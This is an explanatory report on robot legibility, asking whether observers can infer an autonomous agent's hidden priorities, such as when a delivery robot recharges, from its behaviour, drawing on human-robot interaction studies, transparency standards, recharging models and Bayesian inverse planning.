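# Legibility of robot decisions: can observers infer an autonomous agent's hidden priorities from its behaviour?

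## What does it mean to read a robot's priorities from its behaviour?

In robotics, legibility is how easily a person can tell what a robot is trying to do by watching it. Research on legibility developed within human-robot interaction, the study of people and robots in shared spaces. Most of it concerns movement, such as whether people can tell which of two cups an arm is reaching for, or on which side a wheeled robot will pass someone in a corridor. Psychologists contribute accounts of how people interpret one another's actions, and researchers in automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions that reach a goal, contribute many of the formal definitions.

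When a robot stops work to recharge, it has put recharging ahead of finishing the job, but people watching can't see how it made that choice. Robots that make such choices are already common. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to another room. Its battery is at 30%, the trip uses 20%, and there is a charger beside it, so it can leave now or recharge first. Its software contains one of two rules, and an observer can't tell which by looking at the robot. A "task-first" robot delivers whenever the charge covers the trip. A "reserve-first" robot will not finish a job with less than 15% in the battery unless there is a charger where the job ends.

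### Goals, beliefs and priorities

Someone watching this robot might want to know its goals, its beliefs or its priorities. A goal is an outcome the agent is trying to bring about, such as a parcel in the right room or a charged battery. A belief is whatever the program takes to be true about the world, correctly or not, such as the battery level, how much charge the trip will use, or whether there is a charger at the far end. A priority is the rule or weighting that determines which goal the agent pursues when two conflict. The task-first and reserve-first robots have the same goals and may have the same beliefs, but their priorities differ.

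A robot's beliefs and priorities are easy to confuse. A task-first robot that wrongly estimates that a trip will use 35% of its battery will recharge before it leaves, just as a reserve-first robot might, and an onlooker could mistake the bad estimate for caution. Some programs keep beliefs and priorities separate internally. A BDI agent, for instance, organises its decisions as beliefs, desires and intentions, but this helps only someone who can inspect the program.

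Formal planning models also separate a robot's beliefs, goal and priorities. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a robot's planning model as a set of possible facts, a set of actions with their requirements and effects, a starting state, a goal and a cost for each action. The starting state and the descriptions of the actions represent the robot's beliefs. The goal is specified separately, and the costs mostly represent the robot's priorities.

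The observer also has a mental model, which in this field means a person's working picture of what the robot wants, knows and can do. This model may not resemble the robot's actual program, and people ask for explanations when the robot's behaviour departs from the model. Even correct behaviour can prompt them to ask. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that we would also be confused if a toddler made an optimal chess move.

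### Two definitions of legibility

Two groups defined legibility differently in 2012 and 2013, and both definitions are still used. In *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety* (2012), Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch called a robot's behaviour legible if a person can predict its next actions and the behaviour meets that person's expectations.

The researchers measured separately how well people could predict the robot's movements and how well it met their expectations. Eighteen people watched videos of a wheeled robot crossing a walker's path, seen from the walker's point of view. The researchers stopped each video just as the robot began to react to the walker and asked participants to predict its speed and direction. After watching the rest of the clip, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot had met their expectations. They predicted both speed and direction correctly 29.6%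 of the time with a navigation program that took account of people and 22.2% of the time with a standard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average expectation ratings were also close, at 2.69 and 2.59 respectively.

Participants felt somewhat safer on trials where they had predicted correctly or the robot had met their expectations, though both correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.29 in absolute value). Part of the link may come from the questionnaire, because its safety score averages anxiety, agitation and surprise, and a robot that defies expectations surprises people almost by definition.

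Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished legible motion from predictable motion and argued that the two often contradict each other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) gave a longer treatment in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, where legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. The observer therefore reasons from action to goal in the first case and from goal to action in the second. For example, when we see someone pour beans into a grinder, we infer that they want coffee, and when we already know that they want coffee, we expect them to pour beans into the grinder.

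In a standard example, a robot hand has two objects in front of it. Observers who know it is going for the object on the right expect it to reach straight there. But the first part of a straight reach could lead to either object. Swinging out wide to the right reveals the target earlier but looks odd. Similarly, friends who open your diary expect your usual scrawl and would be surprised to find the careful script you use for other people.

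Dragan and Srinivasa object to a 2013 version of the combined definition, arguing that expressing an intention and matching an expectation can conflict. In *Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST) for Robot's Behaviour Legibility*, however, Rossi, Coppola and colleagues prefer a two-part definition, in which people understand the robot's intentions and its behaviour matches what they expect. They have a point about the narrow definition, since knowing a robot's goal is often not enough to predict what it will do.

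The 2012 and 2013 definitions can give different results for the same move by the delivery robot. Suppose the reserve-first robot drives onto the charger at 30% battery. Its immediate goal is obvious within a second or two, so the move is highly legible by the 2013 definition. But a colleague waiting for the parcel expected the robot to set off, so the move is not legible at all by the 2012 definition.

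The narrower definition of legibility is more useful for reading priorities because it separates what a person can infer from what that person happened to expect, but it has to be extended beyond goals. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still treats legibility as reducing ambiguity over possible goals. Sreedharan and colleagues define it as reducing the observer's ambiguity over the possible models the robot is using, which covers priorities as well because a model includes costs. Legibility is then how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goals and priorities from its behaviour, and predictability is how closely that behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

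Pagliarani and colleagues use essentially this pair, with a legibility score that rewards early recognition of the goal. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) instead applies the word to messages a robot sends, such as light signals, and treats a message as more legible the more accurately people interpret it. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2020) had already found authors using "legibility" and "transparency" in different ways. Because usage varies, two papers that both report a more legible robot may have measured quite different things.

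### When priorities show

A robot's goals are easier to infer than its priorities. As a robot moves, its path usually narrows down the possible destinations. Most of the time its goals don't conflict, and until they do, its behaviour doesn't show which one it would put first.

The delivery robot's choice depends on its battery level and whether there is a charger at the destination. These are contextual cues, meaning features of the situation that an observer can use to predict an action. The example considers two values of each. The starting point always has a charger, so the robot can always recharge first.

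| Battery at start | Charger at destination | Battery on arrival if it leaves now | Task-first robot | Reserve-first robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 10% | Delivers | Delivers |
| 30% | No | 10% | Delivers | Recharges first |
| 80% | Yes | 60% | Delivers | Delivers |
| 80% | No | 60% | Delivers | Delivers |

The two robots act differently in only one of the four cases, when the battery is low and there is no charger at the destination. At 80%, either robot arrives with plenty of charge left. At 30% with a charger waiting, the reserve-first robot falls below its 15% line, but the exception in its rule allows the trip. Someone could watch a hundred deliveries that start with a nearly full battery and learn nothing about which rule the robot follows. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available observations can, even in principle, single out one explanation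 of the behaviour.

Even when a robot's choice could reveal its priorities, an observer must know the circumstances to infer them. A visitor who doesn't know that the robot's battery is at 30% or that the next room has no charger will see its departure as an ordinary delivery. The robot's beliefs also matter, because a reserve-first robot that wrongly expects to find a charger will set off just like a task-first one.

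Cars pose the same difficulty. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied how people learn the driving style of a simulated autonomous car. They wrote the car's priorities as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes and so expresses goals and priorities as numbers. In simplified form:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ measures a feature of the drive, such as closeness to another car, acceleration or distance from the goal, and each weight $w$ sets how much that feature counts for or against the drive. Changing the weights turns a defensive car into an aggressive one.

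On an empty highway, the car drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane, whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance from other cars. The trade-off becomes visible when the car has to merge next to another vehicle, because an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front while a defensive one brakes and merges behind. Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 traffic situations for their simulator and treat most of them as uninformative, because the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle.

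Participants in their study who saw the car use one strategy in a given type of situation, and never the opposite one, tended to think it would always use the strategy they had seen. Their predictions were worse than if they had seen neither. This suggests that someone who once sees the delivery robot recharge at 30% may conclude that it always recharges at 30%, and be wrong whenever there is a charger at the destination.

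Robots face the same problem when they watch people. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) starts from the observation that a person's behaviour reveals much more about their goals in some states than in others, and proposes robots that steer people towards the more revealing states. Inferring goals by asking which ones would have made the observed actions sensible is usually called inverse planning, whether a person or a robot is doing it.

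### Transparency and explanation

Waiting for the informative case can take a long time, so observers may want more than behaviour to go on. Transparency is the degree to which an observer has access to an agent's internal state and decision process. A battery display on the delivery robot's lid, for example, would reveal part of its state but not the 15% rule.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe an attempt to turn those degrees into a testable standard, drafted under the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The draft requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. For the end users of a robot it lists four kinds of provision:

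1. a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances;
2. an interactive visualisation or simulation of the same material;
3. a function that answers "why did you just do that?";
4. a function that answers "what would you do if...?"

The what-if function looks the most useful for inferring priorities. A user could ask the delivery robot, while its battery is full, what it would do at 30% with no charger in the next room. The answer, if true, would fill in the one informative row of the table without the user having to wait for that situation to occur.

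An explanation gives the reasons for a robot's decision. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) distinguishes this from transparency, which mostly covers what a robot is doing and how, and so helps people to infer why. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, use a car's turn signal to distinguish explanation from legibility. Other drivers can see from the signal that the car is about to turn right, and can react without knowing the reason.

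Two kinds of explanation matter for priorities. A contrastive explanation gives the reason an agent did one thing and not a named alternative, for example why it recharged and did not deliver. Because a priority is a rule for choosing between goals, asking for a contrastive explanation is close to asking for the priority itself. A faithful explanation identifies the factors that actually produced the decision. Under a similar requirement, which Sreedharan and colleagues call soundness, the decision should change if the stated conditions turn out to be false. Suppose the reserve-first robot says that it recharged because there was no charger at the destination. If there were a charger there, the robot should deliver. "My battery was low" would also be true, but it would not tell a listener that the charger mattered.

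### Who needs the inference

Bystanders have the least information about a robot. Zhu and colleagues point out that most people who meet a robot on a pavement pass it once and have no access to it afterwards, so a later explanation is useless to them. They may not hear or understand a spoken explanation on the spot either, because of traffic noise, headphones or the wrong language, so they depend on what they can see.

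Users live or work with the same robot for months and can build up a mental model of it. They often need to predict how it will resolve a conflict that has not happened yet. For example, Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot what it would do if that person fell down. If the robot were charging at the time, the answer would depend on its priorities.

Designers can read the code or the logs, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that people who debug a system are willing to work in its terms. Designers still need to check that the robot follows the rule they intended, which means testing it in situations where its goals conflict.

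Safety assessors have to judge a system before it goes into service or reconstruct what it did after an accident. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* warns that the simple data recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft of the standard that the IEEE published as IEEE 7001-2021. On its scale for investigators, the draft accordingly requires a log of high-level decisions at level 3 and the reasons behind those decisions at level 4.

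Their own worked example, a fictional vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, stops at level 3. They consider a log of reasons inessential partly because the machine has only a limited number of behaviours. This argument seems weak, because the delivery robot has only two behaviours, deliver and recharge, and in three of the four cases a log of its decisions would be the same under either rule.

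## What do people expect a robot to do when its battery runs low?

People often form an expectation about a robot before it moves. A colleague who sees the delivery robot at 30% battery, with a parcel on board and a charger beside it, will probably guess whether it will leave or plug in. The guess could depend on the battery level, the number of chargers and their distance, the urgency of the job and who is waiting for it. It also depends on what the colleague thinks the robot can perceive.

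Experiments that vary a robot's battery level and charging options and ask people what it will do are hard to find. The closest studies examine how people react to a robot that spends much of the day charging, and how well people predict a robot's behaviour from what the robot can see. Neither kind measures how many people would expect a robot at 30% battery to recharge.

### "Will" and "should"

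To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to demand it. A nurse may expect a robot to go and charge, because it did so yesterday, and still think that it should bring the medicine first. When Lichtenthäler and colleagues asked people how well a robot had met their expectations, the answers could have reflected either judgement. The two may also be harder to separate for robots than for people, since a robot is a product and people naturally assume that its makers built it to do what it should.

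Betting is a good way to measure people's predictions separately from their preferences. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants read a description of a robot's task, looked at a photo of the workspace and bet on whether the robot would succeed, then watched a video of the attempt. Each lost bet on the robot took $2 off their payout, which gave them a reason to bet on what they thought would happen. The bets concerned success at handling objects, but the same method would work for predicting what a robot will do when its battery runs low, using a photo of a battery display and a nearby charger.

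There is more evidence about what people think a robot should do. According to Babel (2024), most people want service robots to be submissive, and they put themselves first in a conflict with a robot. Babel notes that this may clash with jobs that need timely action, such as food delivery. If the same attitude carries over to charging, people will think that a robot should serve whoever is waiting before it recharges. Context probably matters too. Weinberger describes a public exhibit in Karlsruhe where visitors said how a social robot should act in four everyday dilemmas, and their answers varied with the stakes, the social setting and the kind of robot.

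The most direct evidence of what people think a robot should do about charging comes from *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI and Verbal Strategies* (Deshmukh, Lohan and colleagues, 2018). Fifty people rated five statements about robots from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (very important). "Robots should take care of recharging themselves" and "Robots should choose their recharge time wisely" both averaged between 4 and 5. So people want a robot to look after its own battery, but the second statement doesn't specify what a wise choice would be when a job is waiting.

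### How an expectation forms

Many accounts of prediction start from the principle of rational action, on which people expect an agent to do whatever serves its goals best. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) applies the principle to robots. In simplified form:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u} \hat{R}(u)$$

Here $u$ is a possible sequence of actions, $\hat{R}$ is the observer's estimate of the robot's reward function, and $\hat{u}$ is the sequence the observer expects. The observer expects the actions that would score highest if that estimate were correct.

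Suppose a colleague thinks the delivery robot loses one point for every minute the parcel is late, and 20 points if it ends up with little charge in a room without a charger. If recharging takes half an hour, the colleague will expect the robot to leave at once, because losing 20 points is better than losing 30. With a fast charger that needs only ten minutes, the colleague will expect it to recharge. If the parcel is urgent medicine and the robot loses three points a minute, even a ten-minute charge loses it 30 points, so the colleague will again expect it to leave at once. The 20-point penalty no longer applies if the destination has a charger and the robot knows about it.

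People don't do this arithmetic when they meet a robot in a corridor, and nobody seems to have measured how much weight they give each cue. The model is still useful for explaining how someone can read the battery display correctly but predict the wrong action, by misjudging the robot's beliefs or priorities.

When there are several chargers, the observer also has to guess which one the robot will use. Deshmukh and colleagues retell an example from Lindner and Eschenbach in which a robot blocks people's view of a whiteboard while it charges. This looks inconsiderate until someone explains that the robot would have blocked the doorway at any of the other sockets.

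People infer a robot's beliefs and priorities partly by analogy with themselves. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) describes how people predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance, and how they do the same with robots. Appearance may also matter. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examines how it affects the explanations people expect. Fiction probably contributes too. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that it raised the hopes of office workers who had never lived with a robot.

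What people hear in advance can raise or lower these first expectations. Deshmukh and colleagues cite an experiment by Paepcke and Takayama with the robot pets AIBO and Pleo, in which people led to expect a lot were more disappointed, and thought the robot less competent, than people led to expect little. As observers watch the robot, they can revise their view of it each time it does something they did not predict.

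### Guessing what the robot knows

In the "Sally-Anne" test from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Adults normally find this trivial, but *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that some get it wrong when a robot takes Sally's place.

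These adults can probably reason about beliefs but were unsure what a robot knows. For instance, a robot might have a camera elsewhere in the room, or might not keep track of objects at all. Either possibility makes the "wrong" answer more reasonable for a robot than for Sally.

Thellman and Ziemke studied this uncertainty in four experiments with 155 people. Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot facing two baskets. An experimenter put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball silently to the other. The robot then had to point to the ball, and an eye tracker recorded which arm participants glanced at before either moved.

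With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people who glanced at an arm expected the robot to point to the old location, as if they assumed it could see no more than a person could. With a transparent curtain, four of ten expected the old location and six the new one, about what guessing would produce. Each group had 30 people, but most gave no usable glance, and ten predictions are too few to rule out a moderate tendency towards either location.

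The researchers also tried an opaque curtain with noisy baskets, so a person behind it could have worked out where the ball had gone. They conclude that all eight people whose glances were usable thought the robot could work this out too. I put little weight on this result, because the paper's account of which arm people looked at contradicts its own scheme for interpreting the glances.

In the third experiment, the robot behaved as if its eyesight were unlike a person's, pointing correctly despite the opaque curtain or incorrectly despite the transparent one. Only 26% of predictions were right on the first trial, but this rose to 64% on the second and stayed around 70% for the remaining three. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants beforehand what the robot could and couldn't perceive. These participants got 63% of their predictions right, compared with 44% for those who weren't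 told, but the difference was not statistically significant. The information clearly helped only the participants who were told that the robot could see through things that are opaque to humans.

So watching the delivery robot make a few trips may be a faster way for a colleague to learn what it can detect than reading a label. Learning its priorities will take longer, because most deliveries look the same under either rule, whereas the curtain tests gave people useful evidence on every trial.

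### Three weeks with a charging robot

Deshmukh and colleagues also studied people who had time to learn a robot's habits. Five university employees moved their desks into an office with Team Buddy, a wheeled robot 1.2 metres tall that greeted people, passed on messages and carried a ringing phone to the nearest person. It could run for about three hours on a full battery and took about as long to recharge. When its battery ran low, it drove to its charger by itself and stayed there until the battery was full.

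Over 15 working days, the robot was on its charger for 55.1% of the time that people were at their desks. It spent about 4% of that time on tasks and stood idle for the rest. People seem to have been bothered as much by when it charged as by how long it charged. One participant complained that the robot had failed to deliver messages and calendar reminders because it was charging, although it had many idle hours when it could have charged without inconveniencing anyone.

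In interviews, the participants made 38 comments about charging, 25 of them negative. Eight of the negative comments came in the second week and 17 in the third, so familiarity didn't make people more tolerant, though the closing interview may account for part of the rise. One participant recalled a day when the robot had mostly stayed plugged in and said, "I think she's having a bad day," although the robot was following its charging routine. Another participant worked out the charging pattern without prior knowledge of it.

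*Exploring Socially Intelligent Recharge Behaviour for Human-Robot Interaction* (Deshmukh and Aylett, 2014) describes five office workers who spent ten days with a robot. Charging took up 47% of the time that people were present. The study shows that a person can learn a recharging routine by living with it, but not how often people do, since there were only five participants and the researchers did not ask them to predict when the robot would next leave for its charger.

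Other designers have tried to make the battery's state easier to read. Deshmukh and colleagues mention QRIO, a small humanoid that played with toddlers and went to sleep when its battery ran low. Families who owned Pleo, a toy dinosaur, disliked that it had no charge indicator.

### What the robot said while it charged

The group then ran an experiment on what a charging robot should tell people. The 2014 paper by Deshmukh and Aylett reports on 46 participants and the 2018 paper on 50. *How can a robot signal its incapability to perform a certain task* (Lohan, Deshmukh and Aylett, 2014) analyses ten of the 50. The set-up and the robot's lines are also nearly identical in all three papers, so they are better read as successive reports on one experiment than as three independent results.

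Each participant marked an exam paper while the robot greeted them, delivered a message and announced a phone call. A hidden operator controlled the robot. In the first session, the robot said its battery was full and drove over to the desk for each task. In the second session, it stayed on its charger, facing the wall, and spoke from there.

For the second session, the researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. The neutral robot said, "My battery is low, so I am recharging now." The apologetic robot gave the same reason but added "sorry" and "I cannot come there", and it repeated the apology when it had a message or call to deliver. The columns below show the 2018 paper's average ratings on a seven-point scale, with 25 people in each group. The first two columns come from the same 25 people.

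| Statement | Neutral group, robot moving | Neutral group, robot charging | Apologetic group, robot charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| I liked it when the robot greeted me | 5.64 | 5.64 | 5.92 |
| I liked it when it delivered the message | 5.88 | 4.96 | 5.36 |
| I liked it when it delivered the call | 5.56 | 4.76 | 4.88 |
| The robot was useful | 5.60 | 4.60 | 5.16 |
| I felt in its company | 5.16 | 3.88 | 4.84 |
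| The robot noticed me | 5.84 | 5.16 | 3.88 |

Charging lowered every rating in the neutral group except the one for the greeting, and all the drops were statistically significant. When asked directly, people also preferred the moving robot, by 64% to 20%, and the rest had no preference. But everyone met the moving robot first, so novelty wearing off could explain some of the decline.

The apology had much less effect. Only one of ten comparisons between the two groups significantly favoured the apologetic robot. People felt more that they were in its company, but the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.049$). In another comparison, people felt significantly less noticed by the apologetic robot. The earlier report on 46 people is more positive, but it gives no significance tests. It also lists "I felt neglected while TB was recharging" among the items on which the apologetic robot scored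 higher, which would count against the apology unless the researchers had reversed the scale.

The videos are also inconclusive. People stayed closer to the apologetic robot, which the researchers took as a sign of comfort. But the robot had told them it couldn't come over and asked them to use the tablet on its body, so they may just have been doing as it asked. In the ten-person analysis, people tended to respond more slowly to the apologetic robot's phone call, which Lohan and colleagues interpreted as a sign that they were relaxed. In the 2018 analysis of 30 people, they mostly responded faster, which the researchers interpreted as acceptance. Neither difference was significant, and since the researchers interpreted both slower and faster responses favourably, reaction time is weak evidence of whether the apology worked.

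Both robots gave low battery as the reason for charging, so the experiment can't show what difference giving a reason made. It also can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the extra explanation. Neither robot said anything that would help a listener predict its next choice, such as how low the battery had to be before it would charge or whether an urgent call would have made it wait.

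People who had met the apologetic robot placed more importance on robots being able to communicate their limitations ($p = 0.006$). A robot's words can therefore change the standard by which people judge it, even when they do little to improve ratings of its service.

### How robots decide when to recharge

Team Buddy's routine was a version of the most common one, in which the robot goes to recharge when its battery falls below a set level. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) describes this fixed threshold as the standard approach in research and in commercial robots. Someone who can see the battery level should find the rule easy to learn. Some robots, however, recharge when a set time has passed since the last charge, so an observer would need to track that time instead of the battery display.

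A fixed threshold is simple but can waste working time. Wawerla and Vaughan worked out how a robot should act to get the most value from its work when work done later is worth less. In their model, a robot travels between a charger and a work site. It earns a reward for each second of work, and that reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\beta$, slightly below 1, for every second that passes before the robot earns it.

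The first decision is when to stop working. Since work now is worth more than the same work later, the robot gains nothing by leaving early. It should carry on until it has just enough charge to reach the charger, or else ignore the charger and work until the battery is flat. To choose between these, let $R_0$ be the value of the first work session and $T$ the length of a full cycle of charging, travelling and working. A robot that repeats the cycle forever earns

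$$R_\infty = R_0 + R_0\beta^{T} + R_0\beta^{2T} + \dots = \frac{R_0}{1-\beta^{T}}$$

A robot that runs its battery flat earns $R_0$ plus a one-off bonus, $R_+$, for the extra work it does with the energy it would have used for the trip back. It should do this if $R_0 + R_+$ is at least as large as $R_\infty$, that is, if the bonus is worth at least as much as all its future sessions together. That can happen when work loses value very quickly, as in a rescue. The model doesn't include the value of the robot itself, so running flat looks better in the model than it would to most owners.

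The second decision is how long to charge. Robots usually fill the battery each time, but charging delays the work, so a partial charge can be better. Wawerla and Vaughan tested this on a simulated robot whose charger was about 85 seconds from its work. With $\beta = 0.9997$ per second, which halves the value of work roughly every 40 minutes, the best charging time was 1,219 seconds in the model and 1,170 seconds in the simulation, a difference of about 4%.

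By their figures for the battery and the charging current, 1,219 seconds of charging fills only about 24% of the battery. The trip back to the charger uses less than 2%. So the best policy in this case is for the robot to leave the charger with its battery three-quarters empty and work until the battery is almost flat, keeping a small reserve in case the trip back takes longer than usual. Many onlookers would probably think it had a fault. If the robot had only one job to do, it should charge for about 48 minutes, to 57%. If the value of its work halved every five and a half minutes or faster, it should never return to the charger.

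These results come from a simulation with steady charging and known battery use during travel, and real batteries are less regular. Still, the results show that the rational action a person expects can be very different from the one a robot takes. An observer who assumes the robot values a safe reserve will predict an early return and a full charge. To predict this robot correctly, the observer would need to know its discount factor, which the owner sets and the observer cannot see.

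Deshmukh and colleagues propose two charging strategies that are closer to what their office workers wanted. A robot could learn when people are usually at their desks and charge while they are away, or it could charge briefly, finish the waiting jobs and then return to the charger. Both strategies use cues that the workers already know about, so the robot's choices should be easier for them to anticipate, although the researchers did not test this.

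Other programs have no single threshold to learn. Wawerla and Vaughan mention a rule by Spier and McFarland that combines "deficit", how much the robot lacks something, with "cue", a sign that a supply is nearby. Under such a rule, a robot at 40% charge might stop at a charger it passes, while a robot at 30% might keep working because no charger is near. This may be close to what people would do, but Wawerla and Vaughan criticise the rule for being purely reactive and ignoring what the robot loses by switching between jobs.

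*Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) describes a controller that treats charging as one of several internal needs. The controller simulates a flock of virtual agents moving between two points of attraction, one for the battery and one for temperature. Each point's pull changes with its sensor reading, and the share of the flock around each point determines what the robot does. The agents also tend to keep moving in the same direction, so the robot's choice can depend on its recent past as well as its current battery level.

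To test the controller, the researchers put a small robot in an arena where the only charging station was in a hot area. They report that the robot kept its battery charged without overheating. An observer who knew only about the battery might see the robot leave the charger before the battery was full and conclude that it prioritised its task over charging, when it had left because it was too hot.

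## How can an observer work back from actions to goals?

Inverse planning makes explicit how an observer can reason from actions to goals. The observer lists the goals an agent might have, works out what an agent with each goal would probably do, and favours the goals that make the observed behaviour likely. An observer who reasons soundly will still miss any explanation that isn't on the list, as happened with the overheated robot that left its charger early.

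Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict people's actions from their beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from actions. The colleague's points calculation for the delivery robot is a forward model. An inverse model usually contains a forward model, so an observer who is wrong about how robots choose will also misread their choices.

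### Turning actions into probabilities

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the steps:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \, P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the agent act. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add to 1. The same procedure works for priorities if the candidates include rules for choosing between goals.

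The likelihood has to come from a forward model. An observer could assume that agents always take the best available action, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most researchers assume noisy rationality instead, where better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta U_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U_g(a')}}$$

Here $U_g(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an agent with goal $g$, and the sum runs over every action the agent could take. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent chooses well. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely, so an observer can learn nothing about the goal from the agent's behaviour. If the agent has two actions and one is worth two points more, it takes the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5, 88% when $\beta$ is 1, and 98% when $\beta$ is 2.

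Now take the delivery robot, and suppose that it follows its rule with probability 0.88, whichever rule it has. The observer starts with no idea which rule that is, so each has a prior of 0.5. With its battery at 30% and no charger at the destination, the robot sets off. A task-first robot would do this with probability 0.88 and a reserve-first robot with probability 0.12, so

$$P(\text{task-first} \mid \text{delivers}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

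After a second delivery in the same conditions, the observer repeats the calculation with 0.88 and 0.12 as the new priors and gets 0.98. In the other three cases, both rules call for a delivery, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability doesn't change.

| What the observer has seen | Probability that the robot is task-first |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| One delivery at 30% with no charger at the destination | 0.88 |
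| Two deliveries in those conditions | 0.98 |
| One delivery and one recharge in those conditions | 0.50 |
| A hundred deliveries in the other three cases | 0.50 |

The first result matches the robot's reliability only because the priors were equal. An observer who thinks most robots are cautious, and gives task-first a prior of 0.1, reaches 0.45 after one delivery and 0.86 after two. The result also depends on the assumed reliability. If each robot followed its rule only 60% of the time, an observer starting from 0.5 would need ten deliveries and no recharges in the informative case to pass 0.98.

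The observer can also use the result to predict what the robot will do next. After one informative delivery, the chance of another in the same conditions is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. This is lower than 0.88 because the observer might still be wrong about the rule.

### Testing the idea on people

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this calculation. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three places marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a different goal, so participants didn't have to work out whether the dots had goals.

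In many of the mazes, a wall stood between the dot and places A and B. When the wall was solid, the dot had to go around it to reach either place, and participants rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal until it had passed the wall. Other mazes had a gap in the wall that gave a shorter route to B. If the dot still went around, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The dot's path was the same in both mazes, but it was informative only when the dot had passed up a shorter route to B. A delivery at 30% battery is informative for the same reason, since a robot that put its battery reserve first would have recharged.

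In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people watched a dot make up to four complete trips, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The researchers correlated people's average answers with those of three versions of inverse planning and a simple shortcut, which assumes the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

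| Model | Goal, judged partway | Goal, judged in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning scored 0.97 in the first experiment, but the shortcut scored 0.96, so the result is weaker evidence for inverse planning than it appears. The two make the same predictions on most paths. The shortcut's big errors all came from mazes with a gap, when the dot's latest steps were ambiguous and participants had to use its earlier ones.

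The third experiment is more convincing and closer to the case of a robot that might stop at a charger. Participants had to decide whether a detour was a deliberate stop or just a wobble. They were more likely to infer a stop when the detour was long, and when the dot passed through the same place from several starting points. An observer can always fit a path more closely by inventing extra stops, so the model gives a lower prior to goals that include a stop. By the same logic, one roundabout trip past a charger is weak evidence that the robot meant to visit it, but detours to the same charger from different rooms are strong evidence.

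No single model performed best in all three experiments. The researchers fitted $\beta$ separately to each, and the best value was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The value may have been low in the second because the instructions said scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. If so, people who have no idea how a robot makes decisions may also infer less from each of its actions. The researchers compared the models with group averages, which can follow Bayes' rule closely even if few individuals do.

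### When the agent might be mistaken

The maze models assume that the agent knows its surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this inferred that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the other space, even though that truck never appeared.

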